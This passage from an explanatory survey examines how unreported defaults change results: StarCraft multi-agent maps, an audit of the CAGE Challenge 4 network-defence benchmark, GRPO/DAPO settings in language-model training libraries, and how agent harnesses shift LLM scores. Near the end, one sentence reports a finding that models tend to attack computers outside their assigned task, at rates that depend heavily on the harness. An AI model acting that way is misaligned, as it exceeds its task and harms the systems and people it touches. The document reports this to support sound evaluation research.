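In the 2019 results, neither QMIX nor VDN could win on `corridor` or `6h_vs_8z`, while on `MMM2` QMIX won 69% of its battles and VDN won 1%. The six maps included `corridor` and `6h_vs_8z` but left out `MMM2`. A team that copies its list of maps from an earlier paper also inherits this choice.

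### Does the practice continue?

Xu and colleagues published COLA after Hu and colleagues had shown how much QMIX depends on its settings. COLA lets agents infer a shared label for the current situation from their separate observations. Xu and colleagues promised to test every algorithm "in the exact same environmental settings", which covers the game version, but they describe their baseline as "vanilla" QMIX. For their own method, they chose the number of labels by map difficulty, using 32 for hard maps and 4 for easy ones.

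In *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025) extend QMIX with a curriculum that makes the scripted enemy stronger or weaker as the agents improve, and with a new way of crediting individual agents. They describe `corridor` and `3s5z_vs_3s6z` as maps that QMIX has not solved. That seems to contradict the 2021 results, but the two papers ran different experiments.

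| | Hu and colleagues, general settings | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Original SMAC | SMACv2, a later version with random starting positions |
| Training steps | 10 million | 5 million on this map |
| Batch | 128 episodes | 32 episodes |
| Exploration period | 100,000 steps | 50,000 steps |
| QMIX on `3s5z_vs_3s6z` | 75% | About 10% |

The claim that the original benchmark is unsolved has been out of date since 2021, at least on release 4.10. It could be true of SMACv2, which uses random starting positions to prevent agents from memorising one opening and also changes how far units can see and attack. Jin and colleagues kept the old map names for the new versions, which makes it easy to compare their scores with the wrong results.

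The low score also leaves open whether QMIX can solve the SMACv2 maps. The batch size, exploration period and width of 64 units match the values from 2019. Jin and colleagues deliberately used the same values for QMIX and for the part of their method built on it, so the short exploration period may hurt both. But they chose their curriculum's additional settings through a systematic search on separate maps, and did no comparable search for QMIX.

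Their method reached 40% on `3s5z_vs_3s6z`, about 30 points above QMIX. Part of that gain might come from the curriculum making up for poor exploration, since agents that start against weak opponents have more time to discover what works. Running QMIX with the 2021 settings on the same SMACv2 maps would test this.

Jin and colleagues investigated one inherited setting, the episode limit. On MMM2 and `3s5z_vs_3s6z`, they noticed that the limit often stopped battles that their trained agents were winning, and SMAC counts those battles as defeats. They raised the limits from 180 and 170 steps to 250 and 300. Their method then learned faster and won clearly more often on both maps.

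The longer limits depart from Samvelyan and colleagues' benchmark rules, and a fair comparison would have to give QMIX the extra time too. Still, the experiment suggests that some published win rates on these maps reflect how quickly the agents win as well as whether they can win.

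## Undocumented rules in a multi-agent benchmark: the CAGE Challenge 4 audit

CAGE Challenge 4 is a benchmark in which a team of agents defends a simulated computer network. Its documentation leaves out some of the scoring rules, whereas Jin and colleagues could look up the episode limits on their StarCraft maps and raise them. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) read the benchmark's code, reran its two best-known defenders and measured how much the undocumented rules change the scores.

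### The network and its defenders

The benchmark comes from The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence-research partnership of five countries. *CAGE Challenge 4*, TTCP's README file for the benchmark, describes five "blue" agents that each guard part of a military base's network. A scripted "red" attacker starts on one machine in an undefended contractor network and tries to spread. "Green" agents simulate employees at work, who sometimes raise false alarms or open a phishing email that lets red in. The number of machines in each zone changes from episode to episode.

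The blue team starts at zero and can only lose points. It loses between 1 and 10 points, depending on the zone and the phase of the mission, when an employee can't work or reach a service, or when red disrupts a machine. The official score is the average total over 100 episodes of 500 steps. Rice and colleagues found that a blue team that does nothing scores −6,592.68.

Unlike actions in most benchmarks, blue's actions can take several steps. Analysing a machine takes two steps, removing malicious software takes three, and Restore, which resets a machine to a known good state, takes five. According to the README, agents "must wait until their action is completed" before choosing another.

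The field's usual baselines are two defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) describes KEEP, which represents the network as a graph and learns with PPO. H-MARL Expert, by Singh and colleagues, divides the work among specialised sub-policies and came out after the competition. KEEP finished fifth of 14 entries, but none of the four teams above it released code or trained weights, so researchers compare new methods with defenders they can run rather than with the top scorers.

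### Reproducing the published scores

Rice and colleagues packaged each defender in a container, a software environment that fixes the version of every library. They had to add two settings that neither repository declares. One sets the version of a data library, and the code fails to load without it. They then evaluated each defender in four runs of 100 episodes.

| Defender | Published score | Reproduced score | 95% interval |
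|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −193.68 | −191.34 | −202.61 to −180.07 |
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 | −131.34 | −140.61 to −122.08 |

Both published scores hold up. The problems Rice and colleagues found concern what goes into the scores and what happens to researchers who build on the benchmark without the two defenders' code.

### Actions that disappear

At every step, the simulator receives an action for each agent and stores it only if that agent has nothing in progress. The code has no branch for a busy agent, so the simulator discards the new action without an error. It then logs a Sleep, the action for doing nothing. The challenge's lead developer confirmed in April 2024 that this behavior is intentional.

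The simulator then adds up the penalties for the actions it received, including those it discarded. Restore is the only blue action that carries a penalty, which is one point. Suppose an agent starts a Restore at step 100, which keeps it busy through step 104, and sends another Restore at each of the next four steps. The simulator runs one Restore, discards four and deducts five points. Rice and colleagues ran this kind of sequence and confirmed that the simulator penalizes discarded actions.

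The README's reward tables don't list the penalty for Restore. King and colleagues give a penalty of 1 in their paper, so some researchers knew about the basic penalty, but Rice and colleagues found no earlier report that discarded Restores incur the same one. The README's description of the observation that agents receive also doesn't include a busy flag, the signal that an action is still running, so an agent that relies on the documented observation has to count the steps itself.

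The discard rule is fixed for everyone, but the code around the agent doesn't always check the busy flag. H-MARL Expert's wrapper allows only Sleep while an agent is busy, and KEEP's policy picks no action. The benchmark's own vector wrappers, which turn observations into lists of numbers for a neural network, don't check the flag, and neither the README nor the program's output mentions this. If the missing check affects the reported score, it is a hidden default for any researcher who uses one of these wrappers.

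### What the busy check is worth

To measure the effect, Rice and colleagues switched off the check in both released defenders and replayed the same 100 episodes.

| Average per episode | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the check | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Score without the check | −286.90 | −282.41 |
| Points lost | 99.58 | 145.98 |
| Increase in Restore charges | 103.45 | 145.98 |

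H-MARL Expert's agents carried out exactly the same actions in all 100 episodes with and without the check, so they defended the network equally well. Yet the team lost more than twice as many points without the check. KEEP's loss also matches the extra penalties to within the noise. Against nine other scripted attackers, KEEP scored between 81.79 and 155.05 points lower without the check.

The check also widens H-MARL Expert's lead over KEEP, from 4.49 points when neither defender has it to 50.89 when both do. Both defenders' published scores include the check, so this experiment doesn't undermine them. Agents built on the documented observation may score lower, but Rice and colleagues didn't test one, so the size of any loss is unknown.

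The benchmark penalizes a defender for the Restores it runs, even if the defender always waits. KEEP sends about 77 per episode, and the penalties for them make up 41.4% of its total loss. H-MARL Expert sends about 37, and their penalties make up 27.3% of its loss. The difference in Restore penalties accounts for 40.3 of the 50.89 points between them. A reader who knew only the README's tables would attribute the whole gap to interrupted work and successful attacks. KEEP would not necessarily score better by restoring less, since each Restore may also prevent larger penalties.

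### A supervisor whose orders vanished

Rice and colleagues ran into the problem in their own work. They wrote a supervisor program that reads the simulator's true state and orders a Restore wherever red is present, at most once every 32 steps for each agent. For the first month, it sent orders without checking whether the agent was busy. They later compared this version with one that waits until the agent is free, testing both against a harsher attacker they call Wrecker.

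| | Orders sent immediately | Orders held until the agent is free |
|---|---|---|
| Orders carried out, KEEP | 60.5% | 99.0% |
| Orders carried out, H-MARL Expert | 35.8% | 98.9% |
| Share of Wrecker's extra damage recovered, KEEP | 48.7% | 67.3% |
| Share of Wrecker's extra damage recovered, H-MARL Expert | 14.0% | 58.7% |

They had concluded from the first column that H-MARL Expert's hierarchical design was harder to direct. Most of the difference disappeared once the supervisor waited. H-MARL Expert's agents missed more orders because they were busy more often, on 52.9% of steps compared with 38.5% for KEEP.

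A second conclusion also failed. Orders spaced 32 steps apart had seemed 2.6 times as effective as orders sent in a quick burst, but the simulator had run an average of only 14.6 of the burst's 77 orders per episode. When the supervisor waited for agents to be free, the schedule with no minimum gap between orders scored 162.9 points higher than the spaced one.

Waiting raised KEEP's score by 172.7 points per episode and H-MARL Expert's by 316.3 under Wrecker, but by only 25.3 and 27.6 under the standard attacker. Besides the discarded orders, these figures include the effect of the impatient supervisor's 32-step pause, which it started even after an order that had never run. A program that retried as soon as the agent was free would have lost less. Rice and colleagues didn't measure how much of the loss came from the pauses.

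### A published mean is one draw

KEEP picks each action at random from its policy's probabilities. The challenge's evaluation script seeds the environment, which fixes the network and the scenario, but doesn't seed these picks. Running the same command twice therefore gives different scores. Rice and colleagues got −196.5 and −181 from two runs of the same two-episode test.

To see how much this matters, they ran KEEP four times on the same 100 scenarios, changing only the policy's seed. Scores for the same scenario had a standard deviation of 59.39 points from run to run, while the scenarios themselves differed by a standard deviation of only 21.03. The policy's random picks, and everything that followed from them, therefore account for

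59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) = 88.9%

of the variance in a single episode's score. The 95% interval is wide, from 71.6% to 99.8%, and a few extreme episodes contribute a lot. Without the five most variable ones, the share is 72.0%.

Averaging over 100 episodes still leaves a standard error of about 6.3 points, and two runs of the same KEEP policy on the same scenarios differed by as much as 14.9 points. The top two entries on the competition leaderboard are 4.65 points apart, so their order could be due to chance if their scores are as noisy as KEEP's. The gap of about 51 points between KEEP and H-MARL Expert is much too large to be explained by this noise. Like the unused seed in Shmueli and Shperberg's code, the missing policy seed makes a score harder to repeat but doesn't bias it up or down.

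How the policy picks its actions matters far more. When Rice and colleagues made KEEP always take its most probable action, its score fell from −187.32 to −552.22. Researchers don't usually report how the policy picked its actions when they publish scores.

KEEP's own copy of the evaluation script has another fault. When it runs in parallel, it reuses one scenario per worker process, so a 100-episode run with 12 workers covers at most 12 distinct scenarios. Rice and colleagues know of no published score that came from this mode.

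### Unstated choices in KEEP's trainer

KEEP's repository includes a training program, but nothing in it shows which settings produced the released weights. King and colleagues write that they used default settings in most cases, and the settings they do list differ from the program's.

| Setting | King and colleagues' table | Released training program |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 100 | 500 |
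| Episodes per update | 100 | 25 |
| Total episodes | 1,000,000 | 500,000 by default |

The main text of the same paper gives 100,000 episodes instead of a million. According to a comment in the code, improvement stops at around 50,000. Because of a single flag, the code also builds a slightly smaller network than the one in the released weights.

Rice and colleagues found three faults in how the program trains. All 25 copies of the environment share one seed and restart from the same state at every update, so the agents only ever see one network layout. The processes that run the episodes have no fixed seed, so nobody can repeat a training run. The program's memory has five slots, one per agent, but the code fills one slot per episode, so the learner reads the first five episodes of each update and discards the other 20. The number of episodes is therefore a dead parameter above five, because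 raising it adds computing time without changing what the agents learn from.

The program also handles busy agents in a way that King and colleagues' paper doesn't mention. It skips the steps on which an agent is busy and credits the rewards from those steps to the agent's next decision, whereas the standard method credits them to the decision that started the action.

Rice and colleagues tested the busy check by training KEEP from scratch with and without it. They repaired the shared layout and the missing seeds, and used four training seeds for each version. After 100 updates, the agents trained without the check were ahead on all four seeds, by 454 to 1,654 points. From 200 updates onwards they were behind on all four, by 63 to 460 points. Anyone who had stopped at 100 updates would have chosen the worse version. With only four seeds, even this consistent result gives p = 0.125 in a sign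 test. The agents trained without the check also didn't learn to wait, and after 400 updates they still sent about 152 Restores per episode to busy agents.

They then continued training the version with the check on three of the seeds, up to the 2,000 updates named in the program's comment. The final scores were −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97, and only the last matches the released policy's −191.34. The spread of 126.7 points is more than twice the gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert, so a team that retrains KEEP once as a baseline could easily get a much weaker policy than the published one. Two of the three runs were still improving when training stopped, so some of the spread may come from differences in learning speed.

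The effects of the other faults were less clear. On one seed, training on a single layout scored 70.4 points worse at the end than training on fresh layouts, although the single-layout run had been ahead at all four earlier checkpoints. Letting the learner read all 25 episodes raised the score by about 62 points on one seed, for the same amount of experience, and made no clear difference on another.

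### Five published comparisons

Rice and colleagues also checked whether readers can compare published CAGE 4 scores. They read the competition leaderboard and the comparison tables in four 2026 papers that use KEEP or H-MARL as a baseline. In each source, they looked for the exact program and weights, the seeds and spread of scores, the scoring rule and scenario, and the attacker. None of the five sources gives all four kinds of information.

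A baseline's name doesn't identify exactly which program was run. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) report a score of −202.34 for KEEP and disclose that they retrained it. That score falls within the range of scores from repeated runs of the original weights, so it can't show whether retraining changed anything. The KEEP weights in their repository also record different PPO settings from those in their paper, including a clipping range of 0.3, where the paper gives 0.2. Rice and colleagues hadn't asked whether those weights produced the published score.

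The ± sign means different things in different tables. Masukawa and colleagues report ±1.42 for KEEP, which is the spread between three runs of 500 episodes each. The paper on ACDZero, a defender that plans by searching ahead, reports ±21.07 for KEEP over 100 episodes. Rice and colleagues measured spreads between 49.40 and 83.33 for the released KEEP weights. The ACDZero paper's average for KEEP matches the leaderboard to the last digit, but the paper doesn't explain why its spread is smaller than those Rice and colleagues measured.

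The scenario can also differ. The paper on HC-MARL, another hierarchical defender, uses seven defending agents where the benchmark has five. It reports −131.6 and −146.2 for its two versions and −181.62 for H-MARL, but the H-MARL score is for H-MARL Meta, a weaker variant. H-MARL Expert scored −129.53, better than both versions of HC-MARL. The HC-MARL paper's action table also shows about 232 Restores per episode, and the penalties for that many would exceed the 146.2 points that the three-level version lost in total. Either its reward leaves out the Restore penalty, or its scored runs used far fewer Restores.

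Similar doubts apply to precision, the share of a defender's repairs that hit a machine red had compromised. The ACDZero paper reports 61% for KEEP and 71% for its own agent without defining a correct repair. Rice and colleagues scored the same KEEP Restores in two ways. They got 45.6% when red had to be on the machine just before the Restore finished, and 71.6% when an earlier alert about the machine was enough. This 26-point difference is larger than the 10-point lead that ACDZero reports over KEEP.

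The fifth comparison, an evaluation of language-model attackers by Shaikh and colleagues, does better by stating its scoring rule and recomputing its results from its own logs, but it doesn't identify the H-MARL weights or give seeds. Scores also depend on the attacker. The same H-MARL Expert weights score −136.43 against the standard attacker and −842.76 against Wrecker.

Some of these gaps come from the benchmark's tools. The official script doesn't record the reward at each step, the network's true state or the actions that the simulator discarded, so researchers would need their own logging to report them. But they can report seeds, episode counts and which weights they used without new tools.

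### A disclosure checklist

Rice and colleagues propose five disclosures for every published CAGE 4 score:

1. The file hash and size of the trained weights, the version of the code, and whether the weights are the released ones or a retraining.
2. The way the policy picks actions, the environment and policy seeds, the number of episodes, and what the reported spread measures.
3. The scoring rule and the scenario, and, for a precision figure, what counts as correct.
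4. The attacker.
5. Whether action counts cover actions sent or actions carried out, which record they come from, how many Restores the team sent and completed per episode, and whether every agent's actions went through the simulator's main step function, since only those incur the charge.

The first four largely follow earlier recommendations, including those of Henderson and colleagues and Gorsane and colleagues. The fifth applies only to simulators in which actions take time.

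They also recommend that the benchmark reject actions sent to busy agents, add the busy flag to the documented observation, penalize only accepted actions and list the Restore penalty in the README. Changing the penalty would make new scores incomparable with old ones. The maintainers gave that reason in 2024 when they said they would probably leave a related inconsistency in the Restore penalty alone and update the documentation instead. Documenting the existing rules would keep scores comparable and would have been enough to warn most of the affected researchers.

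The audit covers one benchmark and two learned defenders, and Rice and colleagues make no claim about simulators that don't share the benchmark's control code. The previous competition they examined, CAGE Challenge 2, can't have the same fault because its actions finish in a single step. Their supervisor was a scripted rule, so the experiments don't show how well a person giving orders would do. They leave open whether CyberWheel, the other open simulator of similar scale, also discards actions sent to busy agents.

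## Defaults in reinforcement learning and evaluation of language models

Research on language models has even more places where a setting can go unnoticed than CAGE 4 does. The library that trains the model, the separate program that generates its answers and the harness that produces the reported score all have defaults. A harness is the code around a language model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and scores its answers.

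### Training a language model with rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens. To train it on mathematics, a program gives it a question and samples several answers. A checker compares each final answer with the known solution and returns a reward, often 1 if correct and −1 if wrong. The update then makes the tokens in the better answers more likely.

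A common algorithm for this is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a relative of PPO that has no value function. GRPO judges an answer against the other answers to the same question. If a group of G answers earns rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, the mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages, because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

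Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University write out the rest in *DAPO* (2025), which introduces a modified GRPO. The original algorithm maximises

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ [ min( ρᵢₜ Âᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âᵢ ) − β · KLᵢₜ ]

averaged over questions, and the loss is −J. Lᵢ is the length of answer i in tokens. The ratio ρᵢₜ and the clip range ε work as in PPO, with one ratio for each token. The last term is a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from a frozen copy of the model.

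Few teams write this training loop themselves. Most use a library such as TRL, verl or OpenRLHF. These libraries commonly generate answers with a separate engine built for speed, such as vLLM. After each update, the library must load the new weights into the engine before generating the next batch.

### What the name GRPO leaves open

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) collects cases in which research code turns the same model behaviour into different numbers. It names three defaults that differ between TRL, verl and OpenRLHF: how the loss averages over tokens, whether the program filters out groups with identical rewards, and the clip range. It doesn't list each library's values, so readers have to look them up for the version they use. The DAPO paper explains what each setting changes.

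The original GRPO formula averages the loss over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers. DAPO averages it over all the tokens of all the answers together. If one answer has 10 tokens and another has 1,000, the short answer gets half the weight under GRPO and about 1% under DAPO.

| Averaging | Short answer | Long answer | One token of the short answer | One token of the long answer |
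|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per sequence | 50% | 50% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Per token | 1% | 99% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Per-sequence and per-token averaging are both defensible. The DAPO team objects that per-sequence averaging teaches the model too little from good long solutions and punishes long stretches of gibberish too weakly. With per-token averaging, one very long answer can outweigh the rest of its group.

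According to Masters and colleagues, verl also has a mode that sums over the tokens within each answer and then averages over the answers. The relative weights in the example stay at 1% and 99%, but the gradient is 505 times as large as with per-token averaging, and this factor grows as answers get longer. The Adam optimiser cancels most of a constant factor but can't fully cancel one that changes from batch to batch. A gradient-clipping threshold copied from another mode would also take effect at a different point.

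The filter handles groups in which the model's answers to a question are all right or all wrong. Every answer in such a group has zero advantage, so the group adds nothing to the update, but it still counts in the average if it stays in the batch. If 300 of 512 groups are like this and all answers have equal length, the update is about 41% of the size it would be without them. DAPO removes these groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full again. Other code removes them without refilling the batch, which leaves fewer examples per update. Masters and colleagues found that ART, another training library, drops answers with zero advantage by default, and that a filter in RAGEN can skip an entire training step.

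The usual clip range is ε = 0.2, which the DAPO paper describes as the default in most algorithms. For a token that already has a probability of 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 0.012. DAPO raises the upper range to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2, which moves that limit to 0.0128. Rare tokens can then gain probability much faster, because the limits compound. A token that started at 0.01 and hit its limit in ten successive rounds would reach about 0.06 with the old range and 0.12 with the new one.

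TRL offers several of these algorithms within one GRPO trainer. Masters and colleagues count five variants. Four are loss types called `grpo`, `dr_grpo`, `dapo` and `bnpo`, and the fifth is a separate setting that computes the ratio per token or per whole answer, so there may be more than five possible combinations. Because of these options and TRL's default of switching off the penalty, "We trained with GRPO" doesn't identify the loss.

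### How much these settings change the score

The DAPO team tested its changes on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, scoring it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Each row below keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Configuration | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clip range to 0.28 | 38 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 |
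| Average per token | 42 |
| Replace groups with identical results | 50 |

Plain GRPO scored 30, 17 points below the 47 that DeepSeek had reported for its own training run on the same base model with supposedly much the same method. The DAPO team suspected that the DeepSeek paper had left out critical details.

The total gain of 20 points is six problems out of 30, averaged over 32 attempts at the set. The individual gains are less certain because they depend on the order in which the changes were added, and the table shows no variation between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, which fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, changing only the training seed moved one model's score by as much as 7.7 points. That study used a different benchmark and kind of training, but the one-point gain from per-token averaging is well within that range. The DAPO team values per-token averaging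 mainly for making training more stable.

The DAPO paper calls only the clip range and the penalty for cut-off answers defaults, so Masters and colleagues go further than the paper when they describe it as a catalogue of framework defaults that had to be flipped. Per-sequence averaging is part of the original GRPO formula, and the DAPO paper presents its replacement as a new technique. Someone who implements the published GRPO formula is choosing per-sequence averaging. It becomes a hidden default when a library picks the averaging rule and a paper that uses the library reports only "GRPO".

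Masters and colleagues also cite Dr. GRPO, a variant that changes the length normalisation, as evidence that averaging alone can matter. A model trained with it scored 7.3 points higher on AIME 2024 than one baseline and 15.7 points higher than another. Both baselines came from other projects, whose data and code may also have differed, so these gains are weak evidence about the effect of averaging alone.

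### When the trainer and the engine disagree

The trainer needs the engine's answers exactly as the model wrote them. It also needs the probability of each token when it was generated, because the ratio ρ starts at 1 only if both programs compute the same probabilities. Masters and colleagues list several public reports of these requirements not being met.

| Library | Reported failure |
|---|---|
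| verl | The engine returned empty answers and training continued |
| ms-swift | The engine returned garbage for a Gemma 4 model and training continued |
| OpenRLHF | Reward curves with the same seed diverged between vLLM 0.8.1 and 0.8.3 |
| verl | The trainer and the engine split the same conversation into different tokens |

Empty answers may not cause a crash. A checker can mark a whole group of them as wrong, which makes every advantage zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. A filter for identical rewards would then remove the group from the batch, along with the evidence of the problem.

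The last failure in the table affected GRPO training of a small Qwen3 model. The trainer's software inserted an empty reasoning block, which the engine had never processed, into earlier replies. In conversations of about 40,000 tokens, this shifted the markers for the model's own tokens by tens of tokens. Six users reproduced the problem. Rounding can also cause a mismatch, because a trainer and an engine that hold identical weights in a common 16-bit number format can compute different probabilities. Another training library, slime, includes a tool for measuring the difference.

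Scoring failures can also enter training as ordinary rewards. In Verifiers, a library of training environments, an answer gets 0 if the reward function crashes, and that zero is included in the group average. Suppose three of four answers are correct, with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. If the advantage is the reward minus the average, each correct answer gets +0.25. If the checker crashes on one correct answer, that answer gets −0.5 and the other two correct answers get +0.5. The crash trains the model to avoid a correct solution and changes how strongly it learns from the other answers.

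These are mostly bugs, and issue-tracker reports show that they happened but not how often. Masters and colleagues audited 50 popular training and evaluation repositories more systematically, reading each at a fixed version. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs next to its main score. Eleven entries included serious failures in the score, 31 dropped them with no visible count, and nine logged them elsewhere. (The entries total 51 because one repository has two halves that behave differently.) The audit covered only code that computes a publishable result, so it doesn't estimate how common the problem is across all research releases.

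### A harness that turned reasoning off

In the Greek study, a default almost changed the result of a reinforcement-learning experiment. The researchers asked their models to end each answer with a specific line, and called the share of answers without it the "fallback rate". Their Qwen model had a fallback rate of 24% after the first stage of training, and they then used reinforcement learning to reduce it.

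Before measuring the improvement, they reran the old model on the same day as the new one. Its fallback rate was now 1.1%. When they applied the current scoring code to the original answers, they got 24.1%, so the difference came from the answers and not from the scoring code.

The harness wraps each question in a chat template, a fixed pattern of text that also controls whether the model reasons before answering. The template turned reasoning off unless the caller set a flag. The flag was not set, so four graphics cards ran for four hours producing direct answers, which were saved under a filename that labeled them as reasoning output, with no error or warning.

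Comparing the new model's direct answers with the stored figure of 24% would have shown a fall of about 23 points even if reinforcement learning had achieved nothing. The researchers discarded the mislabelled files and made the flag part of their definition of the test. With reasoning on, training did reduce the fallback rate, to 2.5%, while the rate stayed flat in a control group trained on random rewards.

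The same study shows how much the token limit matters, which plays much the same role as the episode limit in a game. With a limit of 1,536 tokens, the original Qwen model reached the limit on 670 of 1,000 questions and scored 20.8. With 4,096 tokens, it scored 77.2. The best fine-tuned version scored 76.5 and wrote much shorter reasoning, so a test with the lower limit could have shown a large gain from fine-tuning that was really due to the shorter reasoning.

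Settings that suited one model also failed on another. OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced reasoning on all 1,000 questions even when the researchers had turned reasoning off. Their code separated reasoning from the answer only when reasoning was turned on, so it scored the two together. For an NVIDIA model, the training library's default made the gradients grow with the number of small batches accumulated before each update. Nothing in the program's output indicated this, so the researchers had to find the setting themselves and change it.

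### Leaving the rest to the recipe

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports such settings in a typical way. It describes Qwen and Llama models trained with GRPO in verl. The appendix lists the learning rate, the training data, 128 questions per step, eight answers per question and several other details, followed by the sentence "Hyperparameters not listed are the defaults of verl's GRPO recipe."

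The table omits the verl version, clip range and averaging rule, so a reader can't be sure what they were. It does give the reward values, 1 and −1, although any two different values would produce the same advantages under the standard formula. The researchers also state that they drew no replacement questions.

The clip range could affect their finding that the trained model had lost much of its variety. On AIME problems, 16 of its answers began in only 3.2 different ways on average, compared with 15.6 for the original model. The DAPO team raised the upper clip range because the usual value made answers too alike. A different value might have preserved more variety here, so the loss may be partly due to the recipe and not to reinforcement learning in general. The clip range matters less for their experiments on which tokens account for the trained model's gains, because those experiments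 analyse the models that the recipe produced, whatever its settings.

### Can the harness change which model wins?

Settings in the evaluation code can change a model's score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the same LLaMA-65B weights scored 63.7 with one team's code and 48.8 with another's. Masters and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in prompts and in how the code extracts the answer.

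A change in score does not always change the ranking. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, divide the variation in benchmark scores into three parts:

total variance = variance from the model + variance from the harness + interaction

The interaction is the part of a score that depends on the particular pairing of model and harness. If it were zero, a better harness would raise every model's score equally, and the models would rank the same in any harness. Readers could still get the order wrong by comparing one model in a good harness with another in a poor one.

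Two models in their data fit this pattern almost perfectly. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Each model scored 34 points higher in the first harness, and Claude led by 22 points in both. But Claude in the weaker harness scored 12 points lower than GPT-5 in the stronger one.

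On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a difference of 9.5 points. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that for long tasks and models of similar ability, the harness often matters at least as much as the model. The figures make that plausible, though testing one model in two harnesses provides little evidence for estimating variance.

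They also report that adding a search tool reversed the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and treat this as evidence of an interaction between model and tool. But the tool added 2.1 to 2.2 points across models, and gains that similar could reverse the ranking only if the two models were almost tied or if only one of them had the tool. The reversal is therefore poor evidence that the two models respond to the tool differently, though it is a good reason to report the tool.

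Masters and colleagues give a cleaner example because they kept the models' recorded behaviour fixed and changed only the scoring. On τ-bench, which tests how well a model uses tools to serve customers, one scoring method checks the final state of a database and others check which tools the model called. Switching methods moved scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

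Simpler tests were much less sensitive. Alternative scoring code changed results by 0.6 points on HumanEval, which has short programming tasks, and by 1.0 on GPQA, which has hard science questions. On SWE-bench Verified, two harnesses running GPT-4o scored 15.6 points apart when missing submissions counted as failures and 13.3 apart when they didn't. One harness failed to submit an answer 50 times out of 500, and the other only four times.

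Ratios can exaggerate small differences. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, cite a sixfold gap between two coding harnesses running Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench Mobile. The scores were 2% and 12% on 50 tasks, which is one task solved versus six. The harnesses may well differ, but a few lucky or unlucky tasks would change the ratio a lot. Gertler and colleagues also note that the comparison did not match the computing power each harness used.

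Safety results can depend on the harness too. Gertler and colleagues report a preliminary OpenAI finding that models' measured tendency to attack computers outside their assigned task can be more than 100 times lower in a production harness with its system prompt than in a research setup. The finding comes from one evaluation, so it is weak evidence about other risks.

Knowing the harness's name is not enough, because its settings may change between runs or even during one. Gertler and colleagues propose saving the effective configuration at the start of a run, important changes during it and the final state. Masters and colleagues propose publishing a "rollout card" containing the record of each run, the scoring rules and a list of what each score leaves out. With the recorded answers, another researcher could apply a different scoring rule without running the model again. In the Greek study,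 the saved answers allowed the researchers to rule out a fault in their scoring code and look for it in the harness.

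## Auditing a codebase by reading it

Rice and colleagues found the discarded-action rule in CAGE Challenge 4 by reading the simulator's code. Anyone can audit another repository the same way without training an agent. The aim is to list the values the program uses and note whether the paper reports each one. The program has to start once to print those values.

### Step 1: Pin the code and its libraries

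Authors often change a repository after publication, so the auditor first has to work out which version produced the published results. Git, the usual system for tracking code, gives every saved version (a commit) its own identifier. If the authors don't name the commit, the last one before the paper appeared is a reasonable guess. The auditor should also record the launch command and the exact version of every installed library.

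Unrecorded library versions can be lost for good. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* reports an audit of a simulated car-charging benchmark by its own developers, who could not recover which versions of NumPy and the simulator's control interface their older runs had used.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) compares papers on robot hands with their released code and links to the files at the exact version compared. In five cases, the code was from a later generation than the paper. According to the README of one project, D-Grasp, the authors had since moved to a newer physics simulator, which made training faster and more stable. The released code therefore did not produce the published numbers.

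### Step 2: Print each value where the program uses it

No single file holds the effective configuration, so the reliable place to read a value is the line of code that uses it. The auditor can print the optimiser object's settings just before the first weight update. In PyTorch these include the small constant in Adam's denominator, which many projects never mention in their own files. The auditor can also build the environment exactly as the training script does, then print its episode limit, frame skip and wrappers.

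Some values change during a run. A printout at the first update won't show that a learning rate is falling slowly to zero, so the auditor should print it again a few updates later. If the program runs many environments in parallel, the auditor should print the values from each worker process, because a worker may load its own copy of the configuration.

### Step 3: Compare each value with the paper

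The auditor then sorts each value into one of three groups: stated in the paper and matching the code, stated but conflicting with the code, or not stated. Most hidden defaults are in the unstated group, but a value the paper misreports, like the warehouse team's discount factor, can also be a hidden default.

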